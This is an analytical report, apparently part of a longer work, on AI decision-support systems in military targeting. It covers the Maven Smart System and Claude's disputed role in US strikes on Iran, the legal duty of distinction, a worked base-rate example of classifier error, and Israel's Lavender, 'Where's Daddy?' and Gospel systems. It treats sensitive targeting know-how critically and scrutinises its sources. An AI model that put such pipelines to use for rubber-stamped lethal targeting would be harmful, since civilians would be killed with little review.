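# AI in military targeting and the liberal norms of restraint and accountability

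## How targets are chosen, where AI enters, and which norms are at stake

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, when, and with which weapon. The armed forces of some liberal democracies have been introducing artificial intelligence into targeting for about a decade, most visibly Israel in Gaza and the United States in its war on Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. Most of the software consists of AI decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and propose, rank or describe targets. These systems don't fire weapons themselves, and people decide whether to act on their output.

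States that use AI in targeting say they fight within limits. Some of these limits come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing how wars are fought, and others from the states' own political traditions. Officers, lawyers and researchers disagree about whether AI helps armed forces keep to the limits or makes them easier to evade. Much of the disagreement is about where in the targeting process the software is used and what people still do themselves.

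### From intelligence to damage assessment

NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, *AJP-3.9*, divides the process into six phases, and a student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has nearly the same ones. A hypothetical radar station on an enemy coast shows how they work.

Targeting starts with governments. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, on which every member government sits, approves the broad categories of targets that forces may attack. It also approves the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when and how its people may use force. The commander turns this guidance into objectives. If one objective is to blind the enemy's air defences, forces have reason to look for coastal radars.

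Analysts then develop the target, which means establishing what the object is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database that holds much of this material. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of Washington Post reporting, describes thousands of potential enemy locations in the database, each with its own number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current. Some entries go back years.

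AI first enters here, with image-recognition software that highlights objects in satellite and drone pictures that look like radars, launchers or vehicles. An analyst can then start with a few hundred marked images instead of many thousands of raw ones. Data fusion links a photograph, a radio emission and an intercepted message that concern the same spot. When the possible target is a person, software can score them by comparing their contacts, movements and phone use with those of known fighters, as the Israeli system Lavender reportedly did for men in Gaza.

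There is little public documentation of how well the image recognition works. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024 and Military Times repeated, the US system Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) applies the 60 percent figure to a narrower task, recognising a tank in good weather. The figures are for software that is now at least two years old.

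Staff next put the radar on a list of candidate targets, and intelligence officers vet it by checking the evidence behind the entry. Operations officers lead validation, in which they ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. In NATO, a board of intelligence, operations and legal staff, chaired by the commander, decides whether to validate the target. A validated radar goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if an attack on it needs conditions, such as a ban on striking by day. Schools, hospitals and other protected places belong on a no-strike list. NATO doctrine specifies that calling something a "target" does not by itself make it lawful to attack.

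A specialist called a weaponeer then matches the radar with a munition, and staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm from the strike. Software can propose the weapon, the aircraft and the angle of attack. It can also rank the whole target list, which matters because a commander with two hundred aircraft and two thousand validated targets will attack the targets at the top.

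Legal review is part of the whole targeting process, at least on paper. NATO doctrine calls for legal advisers to be involved from the beginning. They can ask for more intelligence before giving an opinion, but the commander makes the decision and is responsible for it. The doctrine also requires formal records of the decisions and the legal advice. Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to generate new text, have begun to do some of the legal writing. According to Military Times, the model inside Maven drafted legal justifications for strikes.

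In the US system, a three-star commander usually approves targets, and sensitive ones go higher. An order then goes to a ship or an aircrew. Those carrying out the attack still have a duty to check the target, and should cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that, for example, a radar station is now a clinic, or that the strike would do excessive harm to civilians. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, NATO commands are supposed to track civilian casualties, and the findings inform a recommendation to strike again or to take the target off the list. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the American system can read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

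This sequence describes deliberate targeting, which may take months. Dynamic targeting deals with things that turn up during the current day's operations, such as a missile launcher that has just left a tunnel, and the same checks must be done in whatever time is available. Soldiers call the steps from detecting something to destroying it the kill chain. AI appeals to militaries mainly because it makes the kill chain faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools turn work of hours and sometimes days into seconds. Very little in the public record shows which steps now take less time. That matters for the norms of restraint because people's protection can depend on how long an analyst spends looking at a recent photograph, but not on how long the analyst spends copying coordinates from one system to another.

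### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An article in War on the Rocks uses the familiar example of automated air defences. A crew switches the system on and sets its parameters. The system then detects incoming missiles and fires at them without human approval, because a person could not approve each shot in time. It defends a fixed area against objects with a particular speed and path, and few such objects are civilian.

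Maven is a decision-support system, as Probasco (2024) explicitly says in *Building the Tech Coalition*. Palantir, which makes it, says that people select and approve the targets. The software may influence every stage from discovery to ranking, but a named officer must still give approval.

The distinction between fully autonomous weapons and systems that help people choose targets matters in practice. In its contract dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked that its Claude model not be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither restriction covered helping people choose targets through Maven, which Claude was doing during the dispute. US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review whether they leave room for appropriate human judgment.

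Still, the two categories are closer than their definitions suggest. If an officer approves every target on the screen without examining it, the software has in effect selected the targets, and almost the only difference from the air-defence battery is the legal form of the decision. Conversely, a crew that activates an autonomous system over an empty stretch of sea may have exercised more judgment about what it will hit than a staff officer clicking through a list of buildings in a city.

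### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the usual example of AI in targeting, and more is publicly known about it than about any other such system. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage with computer vision. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected. Palantir took over the work and built a much broader product. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps shaped that product in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which developers worked beside soldiers and produced a new version roughly every 90 days.

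Maven combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications, the military's classified databases and open material such as social media posts into one map of the battlefield. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), it generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems, so an officer could go from identifying a target to ordering the attack on a single screen.

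The Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to $1.3 billion in May 2025, and in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own stable line of funding. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, an average of about 340 a day.

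Strike counts like this measure pace, but they don't show how many of the 13,000 were the right targets or how many candidates people rejected. A rejection rate would be more informative, but the Pentagon has not published one.

Accounts differ on what Claude did inside Maven. Claude joined the system in late 2024, by Klare's account, and in February 2026 it was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). In one version, Claude was a source of targets. According to a Washington Post sentence from early March, quoted by Reece (2026) on his weblog, Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A Wall Street Journal report cited in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) lists target identification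 among Claude's uses, along with intelligence assessments and battle simulations.

In the other version, Claude's role is more clerical. The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One calls it an add-on because the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any language model, and because Claude's job was to synchronise the other modules and make them simpler for the operator to use. According to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, Pentagon officials spoke of turning dense reports into summaries. A week after its first account, the Post used almost the same sentence about targets and coordinates but left out the words about Claude, which may have been a correction or only a routine edit.

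Most of these accounts rest on anonymous sources, so it would be rash to choose between them. They disagree partly over what "target" means. Suppose Claude reads a thousand intercepted messages and flags a warehouse, which an analyst then nominates. Someone who calls anything on the candidate list a target will say that Claude generated one. An officer who uses the word only for what the validation board has passed will say that it did not. Defining the word differently does not settle whether Claude helped rank the targets. Klare and Military Times both report that the combined system orders targets by strategic importance. If the language model shaped that order, it influenced who died first and perhaps who died at all, regardless of who approved the strikes.

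Maven no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon, which insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes", named Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company would not drop its two restrictions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had moved to other models months before, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him on the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok there. But the BBC's sources, cited in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, said Claude was still helping to identify potential targets and write one-page briefs for senior officers in Maven until about a week before the department announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Because a senior official and people using the system differ by months on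 when Maven stopped using Claude, outsiders have little hope of working out what any one model contributed to a given strike.

### The legal duties and the liberal additions

Four legal duties bear on a targeting decision. Distinction requires an attacker to target only fighters and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction gives a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires an attacker to do what is practicable to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. Accountability means that individuals answer for unlawful attacks and commanders answer for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

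The main written source for the first three is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel never joined it, but they accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. NATO's doctrine adds military necessity but warns that it never excuses a breach of the other rules. Human control is not on the list because no treaty makes it a separate duty. States have written it into policy in competing wordings and disagree about whether the law already implies it.

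Autocracies have agreed to much the same law. Liberal democracies add four practices concerning who checks the armed forces.

Civilian control of the military means that elected governments set the aims and limits of a war and officers obey them. For example, the North Atlantic Council has power over target sets, and national capitals must approve certain sensitive targets.

Published rules let outsiders compare conduct with commitments. NATO's targeting doctrine is public, but the United States has been less consistent. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* reports that a 230-page US manual from 2016 on choosing and validating targets appeared online, unredacted, years later, and that the Pentagon was not sure how it got there. Even good rules do little for accountability if the public can read them only by accident.

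Independent review means that people outside the chain of command, such as legislators, judges, inspectors and testing officials, can examine what happens within it. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees much of the testing of new weapons, and Congress can demand answers. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had picked the girls' school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day of the Iran war.

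The last practice is investigation and redress, which means finding out what went wrong, saying so, and then punishing those responsible, compensating victims or changing the procedure. After a US strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The War on the Rocks article bases one of its better arguments on that review. Armed forces learn from mistakes by examining human reasoning, and this learning stops if a system nominates targets in a way no one can follow. The article concludes that militaries should demand systems they can audit, not that they should go without AI.

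Liberal states claim to be bound by these norms even against enemies who hide among civilians or murder prisoners. The legal reason is that, under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians. The moral reason is that a child in an enemy city has done nothing to forfeit protection, whatever nearby soldiers have done.

There is also a strategic argument for restraint, which officials like because it requires no sacrifice. It holds that restraint keeps alliances together, maintains voters' support for the war, and gives a state standing when it asks others to accept rules. The objection is that enemies who ignore such limits and automate freely will be faster. The War on the Rocks article grants that matching the enemy's capability is a baseline requirement, but replies that by abandoning restraint, democracies would give up the one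 advantage their rivals cannot copy. That may be right, but the strategic argument depends on the facts in a way the moral one does not. If a state could win a particular war more easily by killing more civilians, and nobody important minded, the strategic case for restraint would disappear, but civilians would have the same moral claim to protection as before.

### How to tell whether a norm is eroding

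Breaking a rule does not necessarily weaken it. If an army bombs a school and its government denies it, opens an inquiry or apologises, the government is treating the rule as binding. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), where it said that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule, even if the defence is bad. A government rejects a rule, by contrast, when it announces that the rule does not apply to this enemy, or no longer applies at all.

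By this test the United States has not rejected distinction. When an interviewer asked about the Minab strike, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "unlike our adversaries, the Iranians, we never target civilians." He affirmed the norm without qualification, at least in speech, and presented it as a difference between the United States and Iran.

However, a rule can survive in official statements while the staff, time and records that gave it effect disappear. Its meaning can also change while its wording stays the same, because the important words are open to interpretation. NATO reads "feasible" precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances with the information reasonably available. If planners come to see a thousand strikes a day as normal, less checking becomes "practicable" without anyone repealing the rule. On the other hand, software that finds a fresh satellite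 image in seconds makes more checking practicable, and so should raise the standard. Evidence of erosion therefore has to include what officials say after a breach, whether anyone investigates and answers for it, how much the military spends on checking, and how it interprets words like "feasible" over time.

Law and self-imposed policy also need to be treated separately. Under NATO doctrine, targeting guidance may be stricter than the law for policy reasons but may never be looser. It usually is stricter, so a good deal of restraint comes from policy rather than law. In British doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical enemy commander, responsible for many deaths, in a compound close to a cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander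 is also in touch with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, and killing this person would end the talks.

When a government loosens its rules of engagement, it may stay entirely within the law and still shrink the margin it used to keep between its conduct and the legal limit. Whether that counts as erosion depends on the norm in question. The legal prohibition is unchanged, but the liberal habit of stopping short of it has weakened. Public argument tends to confuse the two, with critics calling loosened orders war crimes and defenders answering criticism by pointing out that the strike was legal.

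### The same war without AI

Whether AI has made things better or worse should be judged against the same war, with the same enemy, orders and political leaders, fought without the software. Perfect human judgment is the wrong baseline, because people have made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1999 the CIA, working from outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

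Error rates alone are not enough to compare targeting with and without AI, because the software also changes the number of strikes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a staff without AI attacks 300 targets in a week and gets six wrong, while the same staff with AI attacks 1,000 and gets ten wrong. The error rate has fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent, but more civilians have died. Whether the second week is worse depends on whether the staff would have attacked the other 700 targets later without AI, and whether attacking them early shortened the war.

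The war might not have been slower without AI. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the most efficient such cell on record, which had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This can be read as a hundredfold gain in productivity. But it also means that the Pentagon could perhaps have fought at a similar tempo by hiring more people, and that AI removed people who might each have noticed that a building now had a playground. The finding comes from exercises and measures efficiency. It doesn't show how many errors the 2,000 caught, and large staffs can also pass mistakes along.

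The harder problem is that other changes accompanied the software. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that shortly before the war Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent and reduced the casualty assessment team at the command running the war from ten people to one. The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon halved the staff of its operational test office. In the weeks before the attack, planners also added hundreds of locations to target lists that, according to a former senior defence official, went back decades. If mistaken strikes rose in March 2026, any of these changes could explain it.

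In Gaza, too, the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of command decisions. The Israeli military reportedly permitted more civilian deaths per strike in the same period in which it relied on AI for its target lists. According to the Brennan Center's summary of press investigations, analysts failed to corroborate the software's recommendations partly because they were under immense pressure to approve them quickly. That failure involved both the software and pressure from superiors.

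With the right data, an investigator could separate the effects of the software from those of the orders. They could study a period when the orders changed but the software did not, or compare units with and without the system under the same rules of engagement. Within a single campaign, they could separate mistaken strikes on targets the software first proposed from those on existing targets it only moved up the list, then compare how often reviewers rejected each kind of target. All of this requires the target records, which are classified, and a system that logged who or what proposed each target.

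Even with the records, it may be a mistake to treat AI and policy as separate causes. In an essay summarised by Longreads (2026), Kevin Baker argues that asking whether a chatbot chose the Minab school hides the real story, which is a long human effort to shorten the kill chain by taking people out of it. Defense One traces the same ambition back to Vietnam and Cold War nuclear planning. If Baker is right, the wish for speed produced both the software and the staff cuts, so neither is an independent cause. The software could also encourage staff cuts, since a leader who believes it checks targets may feel safer dismissing the people who used to check them. In that case, even an accurate system could do damage because of what its owners believed about it. It would be more useful for an investigator to ask which change, if reversed, would prevent the next mistaken strike, and the answer may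 differ from one strike to another.

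## Distinction: telling fighters from civilians

The other targeting rules depend on distinction. If military staff mistake a civilian for a fighter, there is no military advantage to weigh against the harm, and using a smaller bomb does not protect the person targeted. AI decision-support systems affect distinction directly because much of their output consists of proposed targets.

### The rule and the presumption in doubt

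Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain groups that fight alongside them. In case of doubt, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Civilians do not lose their protection because there are some fighters among them.

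Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that strike civilians and military objectives without distinction. Its main exception is that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the two-part test in Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether a house, school or place of worship is being used for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it is not.

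The protocol governs wars between states, but its core rules also apply, as customary law, in wars against armed groups such as Hamas. The United States and Israel accept the basic rule but have been slower to accept the presumption of civilian status. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's position in its *Law of War Manual* was that customary law contained no such presumption. Under the revised manual, American commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court treated the exception for direct participation in hostilities as binding customary law and required the army to verify a suspect's identity and activities thoroughly before attacking.

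None of these texts gives a percentage. In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, and Jeffrey Thurnher proposed that doubt rules out an attack when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. This test works tolerably well for a soldier looking at one man through a rifle sight, but it is much less clear what a reasonable attacker would do with a score of 73 out of 100.

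### Why a sensor cannot read off a person's status

A tank is a military objective by its nature, so recognising one settles most of the legal question. That is far from true for a person, whose status depends on what they do and which organisation they belong to.

In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in promoting this body of law, published guidance on direct participation in hostilities. An act counts if it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy, if it causes that harm directly, and if its purpose is to support one side against the other. Under this guidance, someone who drives ammunition to a firing position is taking a direct part in hostilities, while someone who drives it from a factory to a port is not, even though the two trucks could look identical in satellite images.

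Governments and the ICRC also disagree about when members of armed groups may be attacked. The ICRC holds that they lose protection only while they have a continuous combat function. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) treat anyone they identify as a member of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", as a lawful target. The ICRC would therefore classify a cook for that wing as a civilian, while the IDF would classify the cook as a target. Neither position makes lawful targets of police officers, civil defence workers and ministry clerks who have no role in the fighting, even if Hamas pays their salaries.

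A camera can record a man carrying a rifle, but in many war zones shop guards and farmers carry rifles too. Phone records can show that he calls a fighter every evening, but he may be the fighter's brother. People also leave armed groups, and their old contacts don't show when they left. Software can estimate how closely someone resembles known members, but a person first has to decide what "member" means, and the software will apply that definition to the whole population.

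### A worked example: 27,800 names

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians. Most engineers would consider this good performance.

If a classifier flags 90 percent of fighters and 1 percent of civilians in a population of 20,000 fighters and 980,000 civilians, its list will contain 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. About 35 percent of the people on the list will be civilians, despite the low error rate, because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1. Being flagged multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 90, from 1:49 to 90:49, which is a probability of about 65 percent.

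If an officer knows only that the software flagged a person, there is roughly a one in three chance that the person is a civilian. That leaves doubt, so under Article 50 the flag cannot justify an attack by itself, and the officer must keep presuming that the person is a civilian until other evidence turns up. The software is still useful because it narrows a million people to about 28,000 who may deserve an analyst's attention.

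A second source, such as an informant network, might confirm 80 percent of real fighters and wrongly confirm 5 percent of civilians. If its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, 14,400 fighters and 490 civilians remain on the list, and the civilian share falls to about 3 percent. Nearly all of this reduction depends on that independence. If both sources rely on the same phone number, they will tend to be wrong about the same people. The table assumes that in that case the second source confirms half of the wrongly flagged civilians. It also includes a check that the person is a man, assuming that all the fighters are men and that half of the wrongly flagged civilians are women.

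| Evidence used | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| Classifier, then a check that the person is male | 18,000 | 4,900 | 21% |
| Classifier, then a second source with related errors | 14,400 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Classifier, then an independent second source | 14,400 | 490 | 3% |
| Looser classifier (catches 95% of fighters, flags 5% of civilians) | 19,000 | 49,000 | 72% |

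A drawback of the independent check is that it removes 3,600 fighters from the list, and a commander will notice their absence more than that of the 9,310 civilians it also removes.

Even the 3 percent list raises a difficulty, because an officer could find each name 97 percent likely to be a fighter and reasonably feel little doubt, while knowing that the full list contains about 490 civilians. One answer is that the law requires a reasonable belief about each target, and that careful human analysts also make mistakes. The other is that an officer who knows the error rate, and could find many of the 490 by spending another hour on each file, is choosing not to resolve a doubt. The second answer seems stronger wherever that hour is available, as it usually is when the target is asleep at home and can be attacked next week.

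The reliability of a classifier's flags depends as much on the setting as on the software. Used on 500 adults around a tunnel entrance, 400 of them fighters, the same classifier flags 360 fighters and one civilian. A lawyer can learn almost nothing from an accuracy figure that leaves out where the system was used.

### Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and the Gospel

The best-known attempt to score a whole population is Israel's Lavender system. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to him anonymously.

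By their account, the army needed the software because its policy had changed. In earlier wars, it reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home with civilians present, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which about 1,200 people died, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, and staff could not build tens of thousands of cases by hand at the speed the army wanted, so officers turned to software.

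Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak list the kinds of data involved: phone locations, call records, video surveillance, payments, movements and family ties. Officers then set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets.

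The method was probably positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch (2024) infers this from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool "for finding new terrorists". The training data consist of people the army already believes to be militants and a large number of people about whom it has reached no conclusion, but no confirmed civilians. So the software can only estimate the chance that someone with a given profile is already on the army's list.

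A method that Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008 converts the chance that a person is on the army's list of known fighters into the chance that the person is a fighter. It divides the first chance by the share of all fighters who are on the list. If the army has identified a quarter of all fighters, and people with a certain profile have a 20 percent chance of being on its list, then 80 percent of the people with that profile are fighters. This works only if the known fighters are a random sample of all fighters, and intelligence services do not find people at random. Suppose they know half the commanders and far fewer foot soldiers. For a profile that resembles a commander's, the 20 percent should then be divided by a half, so the true chance is 40 percent. The other people with such profiles may be relatives and drivers. Whether Unit 8200 made any such correction is not public.

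The officers said Lavender's typical mistakes included flagging police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. One source, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said the team had labelled employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as "Hamas operatives" in the training data. Software trained this way could apply its labels accurately and still fail the legal test for distinguishing fighters from civilians.

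About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had flagged and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. According to the officers, the army then approved general use of the list and told them to treat a flag much like an order. The list had 37,000 names at its peak, so a 10 percent error implies that about 3,700 people did not belong on it. This error is a share of the list, like the 35 percent in the worked example, and on that measure Lavender did far better than the invented classifier.

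But the real share was probably higher. The checkers apparently tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. Officers also lowered the threshold when targets ran short, and a senior officer called B. recalled superiors shouting at them to bring more. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of the same pressure at the top, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told two days into the war that the army lacked 5,000 approved targets and replied, "I don't care about targets." An accuracy figure measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one, as the last row of the table illustrates.

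Human review did little to correct this. B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly confirming from the voice that the person was male, and said he had "zero added value as a human". In the example, 21 percent of the people on the list are still civilians after that check, which does not screen out civilian men. It also cannot catch what B. described as the most common mistake, when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

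Other software alerted officers when a flagged man came home. One such system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once, and after an alert the army bombed the family house, usually at night. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military was using a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. It also judged phone location alone too imprecise to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. Three of the officers said the army used unguided bombs against junior men to save the expensive ones.

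What a man is doing is one of the few kinds of evidence that separate fighters from civilians, and attacking men at home removes it. A man firing a rocket has more or less identified himself as a fighter, but when he is asleep, the attacker has only his score to go on. If he has gone out, the strike destroys a house where nobody was a lawful target. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation by the same two outlets, describes an attack on 10 October 2023 that killed 40 people in an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor and was away at the time. No public evidence connects that strike to any particular software.

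The officers also described fixed limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. For a junior target, one source said the limit was up to 15 and another said up to 20. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five, which made strikes difficult when families were at home, and then rose again. For some senior commanders, the army approved more than 100 civilian deaths. These limits fall under the law of proportionality, but they also affect distinction. When an officer may kill 20 civilians to reach one fighter, the justification depends entirely on that person being a fighter, and a mistake can leave as many as 21 civilians dead with no military gain.

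The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". A source from the division that ran the system said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. The army bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days of the 2023 war and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", a category of high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources said that the army hit these to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas.

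If the sources are right, the error here is in applying the law, not in recognizing targets. One former official said that "Hamas is everywhere in Gaza," so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can find an office or a meeting place in it. The software may identify that office correctly, but Article 52 also requires that destroying the building offer a definite military advantage, and pressure on civilians is not one. The IDF's published summary of its rules mentions the effective contribution requirement but omits the definite advantage. The omission may be only for brevity, but most high-rises would fail that half of the test.

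### How far the evidence goes

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify members of terrorist groups or predict who belongs to one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said an entry in it cannot be the sole basis for an attack. It said an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm.

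Some of the evidence against the denial comes from named or official sources, including Kochavi's remarks and the Unit 8200 lecture. The lecturer explained that the system ranks people by their resemblance to known militants and that "we rank the results and determine the threshold", though he insisted that people make the decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or a closely related system. Such a system does predict who is a militant, even if the army describes it differently. In November 2023 the army's spokesperson described the Gospel as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace", which is hard to reconcile with the current description of a tool that merely suggests where an analyst might look.

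All the evidence about how officers used the systems in the war, including the 37,000 names, the error rate, the 20 seconds and the allowances, comes from anonymous testimony. The witnesses also don't fully agree. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others dated the approval for automatic use of Lavender's list to about two weeks into the war. Perhaps E. was vague about dates, or the early strikes drew on other lists. The written rules and the testimony could also both be accurate, since an army under pressure can stop following a procedure without repealing it. According to a Washington Post report summarised by the Jerusalem Post, senior officers themselves argued over whether the recommendations of AI tools received enough scrutiny.

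More information has become public since 2024, but less of it has been independently confirmed than its volume suggests. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that named more than 47,000 fighters and marked about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted some 53,000 deaths, which would make about five in six of the dead civilians. The IDF disputed the figures. Senior Israeli officers estimate that two to three civilians have died for each fighter, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. Neither ratio measures how often the army mistook civilians for fighters, because both also include civilians who died beside real fighters.

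The documentary film *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, appeared in September 2026. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), describe interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, in *'NAZA'*. One interviewee, apparently a developer, says that Lavender had a 15 percent margin of error and linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. This figure is for phone numbers rather than people, so it need not contradict the figure of 37,000. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), the film also reports that the "Where's Daddy?" system used children's words to confirm that their fathers were home.

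The Times of Israel's criticisms of the film are partly fair. The film seldom identifies a speaker's role, it gives no date or place for the death of an elderly woman whom Lavender supposedly flagged, and some subtitles are more definite than the Hebrew. The directors had already used some of the testimonies in earlier articles, so the film is not an independent second source. The filmmakers say they verified their witnesses' identities and that Guardian editors had access to the underlying material.

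The army's ten-page answer of 1 October 2026 makes a better point than its earlier denials did. It says the interviewees usually refer only to "limited, initial stages" of intelligence work (Fabian, *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*). It also says the casualty numbers were thresholds above which a more senior commander had to approve a strike, and that the actual numbers were "much lower" (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary*, 2026). The army did not publish those numbers. The Guardian replied that its sources included people involved in final authorisation (The Jewish Chronicle, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*).

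If the army is right about who the witnesses were, their testimony is weaker on allowances, which commanders set and applied, but hardly weaker on distinction. Deciding whether a man belongs to Hamas is intelligence work, and intelligence officers would know whether anyone checked.

### Would machines distinguish better?

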